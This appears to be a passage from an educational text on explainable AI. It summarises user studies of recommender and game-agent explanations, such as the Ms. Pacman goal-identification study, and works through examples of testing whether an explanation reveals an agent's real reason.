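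Waterschoot and Tintarev (2025), in *With Friends Like These, Who Needs Explanations?*, gave 271 people a fuller test of a recommender that chose restaurants for groups of five friends. It followed one of three rules, such as picking the restaurant with the highest total rating. Some participants saw no explanation, some saw a sentence that stated the rule, and some saw the sentence with a chart. They then had to predict a recommendation, find a change that would alter one, and say whether a given recommendation was correct. The table shows the percentage of right answers:

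| Explanation | Predict | Change | Find errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 73 | 52 | 82 |
| Sentence | 81 | 54 | 91 |
| Sentence and chart | 74 | 53 | 84 |

Explanations didn't significantly improve the overall score or people's ratings of their own understanding. Everyone had seen the friends' ratings and six practice recommendations, which may have been enough to work out the rule. The people who saw only the sentence did best on all three tasks. The study was designed to detect medium-sized effects, so it could have missed a small benefit. People also rated their understanding lower after the tasks than before them.

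People can like two explanations of an agent's behaviour equally even when one helps them predict that behaviour much better. In Zhang and colleagues' user study, the odds of a correct prediction were about 14 times as high with explanations based on the agent's decision path as with those based on a sample of its behaviour, but participants had no significant preference between the two. In interviews, some said that an explanation based on the behaviour sample didn't fit the agent's strategy, but they liked it at least as much because it could have been true of another agent. Participants also couldn't reliably tell which explanations contained invented facts.

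Towers, Du and colleagues (2025), in *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification*, asked a harder question, namely what an agent's training had rewarded. They trained four agents to play *Ms. Pacman*. One earned rewards for eating dots, one for eating energy pills and ghosts, one for surviving and one for losing a life quickly. A hundred people saw explanations of these agents' decisions and picked the goal from the four options, so guessing would be right 25% of the time:

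| Explanation | Correct (%) |
|---|---|
| Video of the agent in a similar situation | 53.0 |
| Text and chart of the rewards it expects | 34.9 |
| Sentence describing its next action | 28.7 |
| Image highlighting what influenced it | 22.5 |

People's ratings of how well they understood an explanation did not correlate with their accuracy. With the sentences, more confident answers were less accurate. People chose survival 144 times and losing a life 86 times, although each was correct in 100 cases. Towers and colleagues suspect that people prefer to believe an agent is trying to survive. Such a preference would make it hard to notice that the second frog's developer had mistakenly rewarded it for being near the right-hand edge.

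People can often guess the next move without knowing the reason for it, so the question has to be about a situation where the stated reason and the real one lead to different predictions. Asking what the two frogs will do the next time there are cars wouldn't help, because people will correctly predict that both will move right. If we ask about a clear road, anyone who believes the explanation about cars will probably predict that both will go up, and will be wrong about the second frog.

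The same approach works for our beer shop. Suppose two more beers have the same starting level and biases as the porter, adding up to 3.6. A black IPA, which is dark but hoppy like a pale ale, has factors 1 and 1, and a sour beer has factors 0 and −1. For our customer, whose factors are 0.3 and −0.9, the predicted ratings are 3.0 for the black IPA and 4.5 for the sour beer. If the shop told her it recommended the porter because it's dark, she would expect it to recommend the black IPA next. If it told her that she tends to dislike pale ales and the porter isn't one, she could correctly predict that it would recommend the sour beer.
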